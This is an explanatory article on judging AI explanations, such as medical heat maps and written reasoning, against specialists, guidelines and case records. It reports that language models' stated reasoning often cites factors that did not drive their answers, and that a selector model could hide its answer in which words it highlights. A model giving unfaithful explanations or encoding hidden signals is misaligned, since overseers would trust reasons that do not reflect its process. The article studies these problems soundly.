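# Validating AI explanations by specialist review, professional guidelines and past cases

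## What is being validated, and against what

Many AI systems give reasons along with their outputs. Software that reads medical scans may colour the part of the image that most influenced a finding. A credit model may come with a ranked list of the factors behind a refusal, and a chatbot that answers a clinical question usually writes out an argument. An *explanation* is what a system, or a tool added to it, presents as the reasons for an output. Hospitals, banks and courts want some assurance that an explanation is good before they rely on it. The usual check is to ask specialists, who have professional knowledge of the task but need not know any machine learning, whether the explanation makes sense. Another is to compare it with published professional guidelines or records of past cases. Researchers disagree about how much such checks establish.

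Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and produces a heat map whose hottest area covers the lower lobe of the right lung, where there is a patchy white opacity. A radiologist approves the map. Her approval establishes that the map marks the place where someone with her training would look for pneumonia. Most of the dispute is about whether it also establishes anything about how the model arrived at the diagnosis.

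The heat map in this case is a *saliency map*, which is a feature attribution shown as an image. A *feature attribution* is an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to the output. It can also be a list, and *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from clinical data, with high blood pressure and cholesterol at the top of its list of factors. Language models instead produce *written reasoning* (also called chain of thought), the steps that the model writes out before or with its answer. If a language model had handled the pneumonia case, the radiologist might have received a paragraph about fever, cough and a lobar opacity instead of a heat map.

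Most saliency maps are *post hoc* explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. Grad-CAM, a popular method in medical imaging, uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to measure how strongly the score for "pneumonia", for example, would respond to small changes in that layer. It then overlays the result on the scan. Other methods give different maps. Lago and colleagues applied two of them to one lesion detector, using synthetic mammograms in which they knew exactly where the lesions were. Ablation CAM removes parts of the model and records the effect on the prediction, while Eigen CAM extracts the dominant pattern in the network's internal feature maps. The Ablation CAM maps matched the lesions much better. Because the detector was the same, a radiologist grading those maps would have been grading the mapping method at least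 as much as the detector.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard terms come mostly from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, who judge it by what they already know. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Lago and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity", and other names exist, but the distinction is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) and *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) both draw on the 2020 paper for it.

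Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a judge to illustrate the danger of confusing plausibility with faithfulness. The judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case, because legal consequences depend on reasons that played no part in the prediction, and nothing in the explanation alerts the judge to this.

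An explanation can have either property without the other. In the X-ray case, suppose the model relied either on the opacity in the lobe or on a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its films.

| | Model relied on the opacity | Model relied on the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Map covers the lobe** | plausible and faithful | plausible but unfaithful |
| **Map covers the label** | implausible and unfaithful | implausible but faithful |

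The label would be a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. If the hospital treats many more pneumonia patients than the others, its label predicts pneumonia, but only until the model is used elsewhere. This is a current concern in radiology. John Zech's *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes work on how such confounding variables may make a pneumonia-detecting network perform worse on new data.

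The radiologist can see what the map highlights (the row of the table) but not what the model used (the column). A map can highlight the lobe even if the model did not use it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists other reasons a heat map may overlap with a lesion: the structure of the image, the preprocessing, or tendencies built into the network's design. Her rejections are also hard to interpret. Lago and colleagues describe a map that highlights patient information in the background of an image. It scores badly on plausibility, yet it may correctly describe a flawed classifier, in which case a radiologist who rejected it would be discarding an accurate warning about the model. If she rejected a map that highlighted the label when the model had used the opacity, she might discard a good model because of a bad mapping tool.

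Even when a heat map is faithful to the model, there is a further gap between what it shows and what a reader takes it to mean. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) splits an explanation into evidence and interpretation. Evidence, *e* = *ξ*(*x*, *ŷ*, *M*), is whatever a method extracts from the model *M*, its input *x* and its prediction *ŷ*, such as a set of gradients. The explanation is *E* = *g*(*e*, *x*, *ŷ*, *M*), where *g* is the meaning a person attaches to the evidence. A heat map supplies only a location. If a radiologist takes it to mean "the model recognised consolidation in the lower lobe", that is her own *g*, so when she approves the explanation she is partly approving her own interpretation.

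To find out which column the case belongs in, someone has to test the model. An engineer can rerun the film once with the lobe covered and once with the label covered, and see which change lowers the pneumonia score. This *perturbation test* doesn't require the radiologist's opinion on whether the map looks right.

### Four questions behind one approval

When the radiologist says that the map is fine, she might mean that the patient does have pneumonia, that an opacity in that lobe is a good reason to diagnose pneumonia, that the model used the opacity, or just that the map helped her. Studies of explanations often don't distinguish these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

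Inspecting an explanation map cannot show whether the classifier's output is right, because that depends on the patient. In *PulmoX-Net*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to review 100 Grad-CAM maps from a chest X-ray classifier. The mean plausibility score was 4.39 out of 5, and 95% of the maps corresponded at least partly to the region where the clinicians expected an abnormality. But all 100 maps came from films that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the score does not show how convincing the maps are when the classifier is wrong, which is when a doctor would most want to be warned. Wu and colleagues also report no test of whether the highlighted regions drove the classifications. The clinicians noticed attention to visible artefacts in 9% of the maps, and some of those maps may have been among the more faithful to what the classifier actually used.

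Whether the stated argument is sound is a medical question. Zech points out that a patchy white appearance in the lungs can indicate pneumonia but also many other things. "There is an opacity in the lower lobe, therefore pneumonia" is thus a weak argument without the patient's symptoms, even if the conclusion is true and the model reasoned that way. Standards writers also separate soundness from accuracy about the model. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, distinguishes a *rationale*, the information on which a decision was based, from a *justification*, information sufficient to choose that decision whatever actually caused it. Under the draft's definition, an explanation may express either, so a document can qualify as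 an explanation without making any claim about what happened in the model.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the model, and written reasoning can fall well short of this. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) studied language models in clinical decision support and found that only 19.2% of the symptoms the models cited had driven the answer.

The only way to find out whether an explanation helps users is to watch them work. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three board-certified radiologists read 912 CT images without heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Because they always read with heat maps second, familiarity with the scans may account for some of the gain. Even if the maps accounted for all of it, that would not show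 that the maps were faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg use a fictional example to show that an explanation can help users without accurately describing the model. A tool for explaining a text classifier highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the outputs with the better-looking highlights, and they do better at their task, even though none of the highlights show what the classifier used. A similar tool in radiology would highlight a lobe of the lung when the diagnosis was correct and the patient's shoulder when it was incorrect. Any hospital would find it useful, but it would not show what the model had used.

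Faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a follow-up by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), examines text models in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor sees only those words. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor sees nothing else. But the selector could decide the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one answer and the end for another. To test whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier only the positions of the highlighted words. On a news-topic task where guessing gives 25%, it scored between 35% and 42%, depending on the model. They note that this does not prove that the predictors used the signal, but it does show that a reader who sees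 sensible-looking words may be wrong about how the model used them.

### The yardsticks, and two meanings of "industry standard"

Validation by professional knowledge compares AI explanations with specialists' judgment, professional guidelines or records of past cases. Specialists' judgment is the most common standard. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that most studies of language models' explanations of their own answers measure plausibility by human ratings or by comparison with human-written explanations. For images, software can calculate the comparison. A radiologist outlines the lesion, and the software divides the area shared by the outline and the heat map by the total area they cover together. The result, called intersection over union, runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The heat maps in the lung cancer study averaged 0.72.

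A guideline is useful for checking written reasoning, but of little use for a heat map, which has no steps to compare. A reviewer can go through the language model's paragraph on pneumonia and mark where it follows or departs from the published diagnostic criteria. The degree of match is called *guideline concordance*. A *case record* documents a past case's findings, the decision and, where known, the outcome. In the pneumonia example, a reviewer would look up earlier patients with similar films and see what they turned out to have.

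Specialist review, professional guidelines and past cases can show whether an explanation fits what is known about pneumonia, but not whether it describes how the model works. They can still help catch shortcuts. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the hope that heat maps will let physicians see when a model is focusing on irrelevant spots. For example, a radiologist might see that the map highlights the hospital's label. This reveals a shortcut only if the map accurately shows what the model relied on, so her check assumes the accuracy it was supposed to test.

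The phrase "industry standard" is confusing because people use it for two unrelated things. One is a professional standard, such as a clinical guideline or a bank's lending rules, with which a reviewer compares the content of an explanation. The other is a technical standard on how to produce or evaluate explanations in general. The specification that ISO/IEC published in September 2025 is technical. It covers explanation methods across the life of an AI system and includes a clause on evaluating the explainability component, but it gives no guidance on diagnosing a disease such as pneumonia. The framework of Lago and colleagues is also technical, but it is a proposal, not an adopted standard. It puts tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity before any trial of usefulness with medical experts, and it sets no pass marks. If a vendor says its explanations meet industry standards, a buyer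 should ask which kind the vendor means, because an explanation can agree fully with a pneumonia guideline even if nobody has tested whether it describes the model.

### Review as a diagnostic test

When people use specialist review to judge whether an explanation is faithful, the review is a kind of diagnostic test. Faithfulness is the condition, and approval is a positive result. The value of an approval therefore depends on the *false-approval rate*, the share of unfaithful explanations that reviewers accept.

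Some invented numbers make the point. Take 200 explanations, half of them faithful. Reviewers approve 90% of the faithful ones and 80% of the unfaithful ones, so they approve 90 and 80 respectively, 170 in all. Of those 170, 90 are faithful, or about 53%. Before the review the figure was 50%. If the reviewers had passed only 20% of the unfaithful explanations, they would have approved 90 and 20, and about 82% of the approved ones would have been faithful. In general, with *p* for the share of explanations that are faithful, *a* for the approval rate among those and *b* for the false-approval rate,

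P(faithful | approved) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The chance that an approved explanation is faithful depends as much on the share of explanations that were faithful before review as on the reviewers. If only one explanation in five is faithful, that chance falls back to 53%, even with the stricter reviewers, who pass 20% of unfaithful explanations.

More reviewers may not help much. Approval by one lenient reviewer multiplies the odds of faithfulness by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If three such reviewers all approve, and their mistakes are independent, the probability of faithfulness rises from 50% to about 59%. But radiologists learn from similar cases and expect pneumonia in similar places, so they will tend to all approve a map that wrongly covers the lobe, which makes 59% an overestimate.

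A high approval rate is also uninformative by itself. In the first example, the reviewers approved 85% of the explanations. Strict reviewers would also approve 85% if about 93% of the explanations were faithful, and then an approved explanation would be faithful about 98% of the time. Readers of a study that reports only the 85% cannot tell which case applies. To get the false-approval rate, researchers have to show specialists explanations known to be unfaithful and count how many they approve, as a few experiments have done.

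It is hard to know which explanations are unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they have to use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg would also object to sorting explanations into faithful and unfaithful. They argue that any explanation simplifies the model, so perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. The arithmetic still works if somebody sets the threshold beforehand. For the X-ray, that means deciding how far the pneumonia score must fall when the engineer covers the lobe for the map to count as faithful.

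## The view that specialists' agreement validates an explanation

Many developers treat specialists' agreement as evidence about the model as well as about the explanation. A radiologist knows which parts of a film bear on pneumonia, so if a heat map highlights those parts, the model has probably learned to rely on the right features. *LMeRAN* presents a chest X-ray classifier whose developers invited medical experts to inspect heat maps of its attention, and also calculated how far the maps overlapped with lesions already marked in the data. They concluded that the two checks confirmed "the validity and reliability of the extracted features", which is a claim about what the classifier learned. In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanation methods for medical imaging, Fayaz, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly hold that clinicians can validate a prediction by relating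 the highlighted regions to what they know about the disease.

This approach is popular among researchers who evaluate explanations. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of the practice in explainable AI (XAI), cites a review by Nauta and colleagues of 312 papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 (37.6%) measured plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria. Most such evaluations use software to compare explanations with stored human annotations, because that is cheaper than hiring specialists.

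Direct review by specialists is much rarer. Saarela and Podgorelec more recently reviewed 512 articles and found that almost 60% had no evaluation of any kind and only 8% had a qualitative evaluation with domain experts (cited in Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024, *Clinicians' Voice*). The two reviews counted different things in different sets of papers, so they don't show a trend.

### Choosing cases, reviewers and questions

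The choice of cases limits what a review can find. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* compared the model's heat maps with chest radiologists' markings of pneumonia on 20 randomly selected films. If one map in twenty had a serious fault, a random sample of 20 would include no faulty map about 36% of the time. Randomly selected outputs from an accurate model are also mostly correct, so the developer has to add errors on purpose to avoid the gap in Wu and colleagues' review.

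The next step is to decide who reviews the explanations and what they are asked. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, offer a protocol for medicine. It has 14 items, and clinicians rate three of them on four-point scales:

| Attribute | What the clinician judges | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain relevance | whether the explanation bears on the clinical task | very irrelevant | very relevant |
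| Coherence | whether it fits medical knowledge and clinical consensus | very incoherent | very coherent |
| Actionability | whether a clinician can safely act on it | not actionable | highly actionable |

Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding the three ratings together, except to get a rough impression of usability. They give the example of length of stay, which is relevant because patients who have been in hospital for a long time are at higher risk of getting worse, but which a clinician can't do anything about. They recommend using several experts because expert reasoning varies. They set no general pass mark because the right threshold depends on what the explanation is for.

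The checklist has a separate item for correctness, defined as the share of explanations that match a ground truth. Brankovic and colleagues describe a hypothetical system whose explanations match the ground truth only 40% of the time, although an expert considers the main factors clinically relevant. They would want both results reported. However, a ground truth for an explanation is hard to find. For images, they suggest measuring how well the heat map matches known relevant regions. In practice, radiologists have usually marked those regions, so the correctness score is another comparison with specialists' judgement. Other items cover confidence, consistency between explanation methods, causal validity and bias, but none includes a perturbation test. A developer could therefore complete the checklist without learning whether the explanations are faithful. Brankovic and colleagues call the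 checklist provisional and plan to revise it with a wider group of experts.

### When two reviewers agree

If there is more than one reviewer, the developer also has to report how much they agree. The obvious measure, the percentage of cases on which they gave the same answer, can be misleading when reviewers approve almost everything.

Suppose two radiologists each judge the same 100 explanations. Both approve 80, both reject 4, and they split on the other 16, with each approving 8 that the other rejects. Their raw agreement is 84%. But each approved 88 of the 100 explanations, and two people who each approved 88% at random would agree 78.88% of the time. They would both approve 77.44% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and both reject 1.44% of the time (0.12 × 0.12).

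*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.84 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) ≈ 0.24.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so these radiologists agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. If they had both approved 42 explanations, both rejected 42, and disagreed on the other 16, raw agreement would still be 84% but kappa would be 0.68.

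The value is low because the two radiologists mostly disagreed about which explanations to reject. Each rejected 12, and only 4 of those were the same. For someone who wants reviewers to catch bad explanations, that one-in-three agreement matters more than the 84%.

Kappa measures only how much reviewers agree with each other, so two radiologists who share a mistaken belief about what the model does can have a kappa of 1.

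### Comparing explanations with marks made beforehand

A reviewer who sees the heat map first may convince herself that it is right. One way to avoid this is to have specialists mark the relevant region before they see any map, then use software to compare their region with the model's. The usual measure is intersection over union, the overlap score introduced earlier. If the radiologist's region covers 400 pixels, the model's region covers 500, and they share 300, then together they cover 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 pixels, and the score is 300/600 = 0.5.

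Very different maps can get the same score. A map of 200 pixels that lies entirely inside the radiologist's region also scores 0.5, but it leaves out half the lesion. A map of 800 pixels that covers her whole region and an equal area outside it scores 0.5 too, but it includes a lot of healthy tissue.

The score also depends on the cutoff for which pixels in the heat map count as highlighted. Every pixel has some value, so someone has to choose that cutoff. *LMeRAN* counted pixels with an attention value above 0.4. A stricter cutoff would have shrunk the highlighted region and changed the score, even with the same model and map.

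*Hit rate* avoids this problem by using only the hottest pixel. If that pixel falls inside the specialist's region, the map scores a hit. This measure is less sensitive to shape, and its result can differ sharply from the overlap score. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows a map for fluid around the lungs that counts as a hit although its overlap score is only 0.078. It also shows a radiologist's outline that scores 0.682 on overlap, although the single point chosen to represent the condition is a miss.

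An overlap score should also be compared with the overlap between radiologists, since they don't draw identical outlines. For *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, radiologists drew boxes around the heart and lungs, with an average overlap of about 0.92. That target is large and familiar. Small or irregular lesions are harder to outline, so a score that would be poor for a chest box might be as good as radiologists manage on a nodule. *Multi-Caption Guided Weakly Supervised Disease Localization on Medical Cancer Images* reports an overlap of 0.890 on 100 images that four radiologists had annotated, and presents this as support for the method's clinical relevance. To judge that score, readers would need to know how well the four radiologists' outlines overlapped with each other.

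Saporta and colleagues included that human comparison in their benchmark. Two board-certified radiologists outlined ten conditions on chest X-rays to provide the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same conditions, which gave a human score against the reference. The team tested seven saliency methods and three types of network, combining groups of 30 networks to make each prediction. They left out pneumonia because they regard it as a clinical diagnosis that cannot be made from an X-ray alone.

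The best combination was Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network. To avoid penalising the maps for the classifier's mistakes, the main comparison used only films where the classifier had correctly found the condition. The maps' average overlap was still 26.6% lower than the radiologists' in the July 2022 preprint, and 24.0% lower in the version published that October. Their hit rate was 29.4% lower. The overlap gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. The networks are now several years old, but researchers still use the data, for example to test *MedicalPatchNet*, a newer self-explainable classifier.

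Agreement between saliency maps and specialists is hard to interpret as evidence about the model. In the benchmark, the classifier was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet the hottest point of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether poor scores are due to the model or the saliency method. Good scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. On consolidation, the kind of opacity a radiologist might take for pneumonia, the maps' overlap was 56.1% better than the benchmark radiologists', but that is little reason to think the classifier understood consolidation better than they did.

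### Scoring written reasoning against experts' criteria

Written reasoning has no region to outline, so specialists have to mark the relevant factors instead. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) automate this for language models. They worked with ten experts in medicine, cosmology and psychology to list the criteria that matter for seven tasks. For predicting whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis, for example, one criterion is age over 65. An AI research tool drafted each list from the literature, and the experts removed, added and revised criteria until they were satisfied.

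A language model, GPT-5-mini, then scores each explanation. It splits the explanation into individual claims, discards those that are irrelevant or not supported by the patient's data, and groups the rest by the criterion they relate to. Each group scores 1 if it fully matches its criterion, 0.5 if it partly matches, and 0 if it doesn't. Each claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to, and discarded claims get 0. The final score is the average over all claims.

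Suppose a model's explanation for predicting sepsis is that the patient is 72, her temperature is 39 °C, she looks anxious, and sepsis is dangerous. Her age fully matches a criterion, so it scores 1. Her temperature might score 0.5, because the relevant criterion requires at least two abnormal signs. The other two claims score 0, so the explanation scores 1.5/4, or about 0.38. If the explanation had included only her age, it would have scored 1.

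Havaldar and colleagues tested six models on 100 examples of each task. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2-Pro scored 0.90 on inferring properties of the universe from maps of its matter, but 0.43 on sepsis. No model scored above 0.57 on sepsis with any of the four prompting styles. In a modest check of the scoring, pairs of machine-learning PhD students trained by the experts annotated 35 examples, and each expert examined 10 to 20 claims. Agreement was generally good, although the prompts for medicine needed extra work because medical criteria often combine several symptoms.

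Havaldar and colleagues present "expert alignment" as a third property besides plausibility and faithfulness. On the definitions used here, it is a form of plausibility, since it compares an explanation with what specialists already believe. They also tested whether expert alignment correlates with accuracy, as defenders of specialist review would expect, and found that most of the correlations were weak or not statistically significant. They conclude that high-performing models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning. The scores don't establish this, because they are based entirely on what the models wrote. A model may rely on a patient's age without mentioning it, and it may also mention details it didn't rely on. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, many cited symptoms had no effect on the answer.

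### A study that claims to meet the checklist

Rotbei, Matías Soler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, claim that their work satisfies CLIX-M. They used the records of 1,415 people with diabetes who had come to the emergency departments of eleven Spanish hospitals with blood sugar that was too low (hypoglycaemia) or too high (hyperglycaemia). They used eight types of model to tell the two conditions apart from routine data. Accuracy reached 74% with 20 predictors and 70% with the five most important.

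The explanations suggested that patients over 87 mostly had low blood sugar, and that younger patients tended to have high blood sugar if their temperature was above 36 °C, their kidneys were failing and their platelet count was below 200,000. Practising clinicians compared the models' "decision paths" with standard clinical protocols, and the researchers looked for support in the medical literature. They concluded that the patterns reflect "mechanistic clinical relationships rather than coincidental correlations". This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the article that their explanation methods do not establish causal relationships.

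The clinicians could check whether age, kidney function and the other factors have a recognised connection with blood sugar. The article's main text doesn't include how many clinicians took part, how they rated the paths or how often they agreed, so readers can't tell from it how demanding the check was. The article also attributes a principle of "simulatability" to CLIX-M, meaning that a simpler method can reproduce the model's logic, but this principle is not among the checklist's 14 items.

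The literature search was also a weak check. The models associated higher white-cell counts with low blood sugar. Rotbei and colleagues cite research linking white cells to the body's response to low blood sugar, but they also cite research linking high counts to dangerously high blood sugar, so the opposite pattern would have looked just as plausible. The temperature threshold should also have raised questions, because the article describes patients above 36 °C as having a fever, and 36 °C is normal for a healthy adult.

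The clinicians could not have checked whether the models worked as the explanations suggested. The paths seem to come from surrogate trees, simple decision trees built to imitate a more complex model. The main text gives no figure for how often the trees gave the same answers as the models they imitated. Among the other explanations, the scores for each factor's contribution came from one model, the curves showing each factor's effect from another, and the overall ranking from a third. Agreement among these explanations suggests a pattern in the data, but it doesn't show that any one model used the whole pattern.

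Another problem is that the researchers replaced missing values with −1, which puts a patient with a missing platelet count on the same side of the threshold as a patient with a low count. A clinician who reads "platelets below 200,000" in a decision path would not see this. Fewer than 5% of values were missing for each variable, so it may have made little difference.

The clinicians' approval is also weak evidence that the models were any good. In the first analysis, 897 of 1,215 patients had low blood sugar, so a program that always answered "low" would have been right 73.8% of the time. In the second, it would have been right for 985 of 1,415 patients, or 69.6%. The best models' accuracy was almost the same. One of the eight models, which tied for the highest accuracy in both analyses, identified every patient with low blood sugar and none with high blood sugar. It therefore gave everyone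 the same answer, without using age or kidney function.

### Errors that accuracy scores hide

The best argument for specialist review is that specialists sometimes catch dangerous errors that a test of accuracy would miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the classic example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the models produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

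The model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, which any doctor would find alarming. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals tended to put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, where they did better than average. The model might have recommended sending these patients home. Finding the problem took someone who knew how doctors treat asthma. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed it, because those records contained the same pattern.

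The researchers rejected a more accurate neural network trained on the same data because they couldn't see what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later used models that add up a visible contribution from each factor. They found the asthma effect again, and this time an expert could correct it.

In this case the doctors were reading the rules and contributions that the models used to calculate their predictions, so their objection to the asthma rule was an objection to the model itself. A radiologist who objects to a Grad-CAM map, however, may be objecting only to the tool that produced the map.

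Post hoc maps can still be useful. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks trained to detect the disease on chest X-rays. The training films of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. The networks did extremely well on new films from the same sources and much worse on films from elsewhere. Saliency maps highlighted areas such as the edges of the film and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Someone has to examine the maps to notice this, but they don't need to be a radiologist to see that the letters aren't signs of disease.

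Besides examining the maps, DeGrave and colleagues altered the films to see how the predictions changed. The drop in accuracy on outside films was independent evidence that something was wrong. Some later studies look for the same faults. In *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, researchers checked whether maps highlighted image borders, background or structures outside the lungs. They also measured overlap with lung outlines they had drawn. This is a looser test than overlap with a lesion, because a map can highlight the wrong part of the lung and still score well.

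These cases are a good reason to show explanations to specialists. But in both, the useful result was a rejection, whereas developers mostly cite approvals. Doctors objected to the asthma rule, but that doesn't mean that a rule they accept is the one the model uses. Specialists can also be wrong to reject an explanation, since they may object to a real sign of disease that medicine has not yet recognised.

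A better argument for trusting approvals is that some agreements would be unlikely to occur by chance. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* trained a network using labels that showed only whether each film had pneumonia, not where. On the 20 films that radiologists marked, the average overlap between their marks and the network's heat maps was 0.82. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the network had been using something unrelated to the pneumonia.

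How remarkable a match is depends on the size of the target. If a lesion covers 2% of a film, the hottest point of a random map has a 2% chance of landing on it. If the target is the lungs and they fill a third of the film, the chance is one in three. But real maps are not random, and they can land on a lesion just because it is bright or has sharp edges, a risk raised in the breast MRI study in the previous section. A developer who uses this argument therefore has to show that the maps would look different if the model were using something else. Some critics go further and argue that plausibility is no evidence about the model at all.

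### Whether approved models travel better

Defenders also argue that specialist review can help hospitals choose a model. Pneumonia affects the lungs in much the same way in every hospital, but scanners, film labels and admission policies differ. A model that relies on signs of the disease should therefore keep working at a new hospital, unlike one that relies on a shortcut. If specialists can tell from a model's explanations which kind it is, they can warn a hospital before it buys the second kind.

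The COVID-19 work supports the part of this argument that says shortcuts can make a model fail elsewhere, but it doesn't show that models with approved explanations do better. Rotbei and colleagues say that cutting their predictors from 20 to five "significantly improved generalizability", but accuracy fell by four or five percentage points. They tested the models only by repeatedly dividing up the same set of patients, and no outside hospital took part.

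Specialists may also recognise a factor that does not cause the outcome. Brankovic and colleagues point out that popular attribution methods show correlations, not causes. A clinician may approve of a factor because it usually accompanies the disease, and that association may be weaker at another hospital. Even a known cause can be associated with different outcomes in different places. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet in the records that Caruana and colleagues studied, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. A model corrected to agree with the doctors would have fitted those records slightly less well, and its performance elsewhere would have depended partly on how other hospitals treated their asthma patients.

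To test this directly, researchers could ask specialists to rate the explanations of several models, then run the models at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. If the models with the best ratings lost the least accuracy, developers would have good reason to treat specialists' approval as evidence that a model will stay accurate at new hospitals. Without such results, the claim is reasonable but largely untested.

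## The view that guidelines and past cases are a firmer yardstick

Two radiologists may disagree about the same heat map, and neither usually says beforehand what would make her reject it. Supporters of guidelines and case records think reviewers can reduce this problem by using a standard that existed before the explanation did. A professional society publishes its guideline without having seen the AI system's output, and anyone with a copy can check a reviewer's judgment against it. A reviewer who must name the recommendation that an explanation contradicts also has less room for personal taste than one who only has to say whether the explanation makes sense.

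Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, base their case for guidelines on how medical bodies write them. Expert panels weigh the benefits and harms of each action, and the better guidelines state how strong each recommendation is and how certain the evidence is. Tan, Dai and colleagues also think it would cost far too much to have clinicians test every new model on every recommendation. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, value clinical reference works because publishers keep them up to date and issue editions for different regions.

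The attraction of past cases is that they can contain the reasons a clinician gave for a decision about a real patient. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MedCaseReasoning* that a diagnosis needs defensible reasoning as well as the right answer, because doctors have to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Guidelines go out of date and records can be biased, but supporters can reply that a written standard is at least available for people to criticise.

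### Marking an explanation against a guideline

To measure guideline concordance, a reviewer first splits the guideline into conditions that must be true of the patient and actions that the clinician should then take or avoid. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a version of this for software. For each guideline, the researchers write down the decision conditions, the rules for inferring any condition that the patient's notes don't state directly, and a graph that leads from conditions to decisions. A patient's path through the graph gives the steps that a guideline-based explanation should contain.

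The reviewer then matches each step of the explanation to a condition or action. This can show that the explanation omits something on the path, contradicts it, or includes a step the guideline doesn't support.

The American Academy of Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery publishes a guideline on Ménière's disease, an inner-ear disorder that causes attacks of vertigo and hearing loss. Suppose a chatbot writes that a patient has had three attacks of vertigo, each lasting about two hours, with ringing and fullness in her left ear, so she has Ménière's disease. It adds that her anxiety suggests high pressure in the inner ear. Because a change of diet and a diuretic have not helped, it recommends positive pressure therapy, in which a device sends pulses of air into the ear.

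| Guideline, simplified | Chatbot's explanation | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| At least two attacks of vertigo lasting 20 minutes to 12 hours | Three attacks of about two hours | match |
| Fluctuating hearing, ringing or fullness in the affected ear | Ringing and fullness in the left ear | match |
| Hearing test shows loss at low to middle frequencies | Absent | omission |
| No other disorder explains the symptoms better | Absent | omission |
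| Do not prescribe positive pressure therapy | Recommends it | contradiction |
| No corresponding item | Anxiety suggests high pressure in the ear | unsupported step |

The explanation matches two of the guideline's five items, or 40%. Removing the remark about anxiety would not change that figure, so the reviewer has to report unsupported steps separately. The figure also gives the missing hearing test the same weight as recommending a treatment that the guideline advises against.

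*Multidimensional Evaluation of Guideline-Based Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses in Traditional Chinese* reports the mistake about positive pressure therapy. The study tested three chatbots on questions drawn from the Academy's guideline, and only one response conflicted with it. Grok 3 suggested considering positive pressure therapy when conservative treatment had failed, although the guideline's tenth key statement recommends against it. The response was detailed, had references, and attributed the advice to the Academy's own guideline. A doctor might well have approved it on general impression, but would have seen the conflict by checking the guideline.

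That is about as good an example as supporters of guidelines could find. The other responses' high scores are less impressive because the questions were direct requests for recommendations, so a chatbot could answer them by reproducing the guideline, without reasoning through a patient's case.

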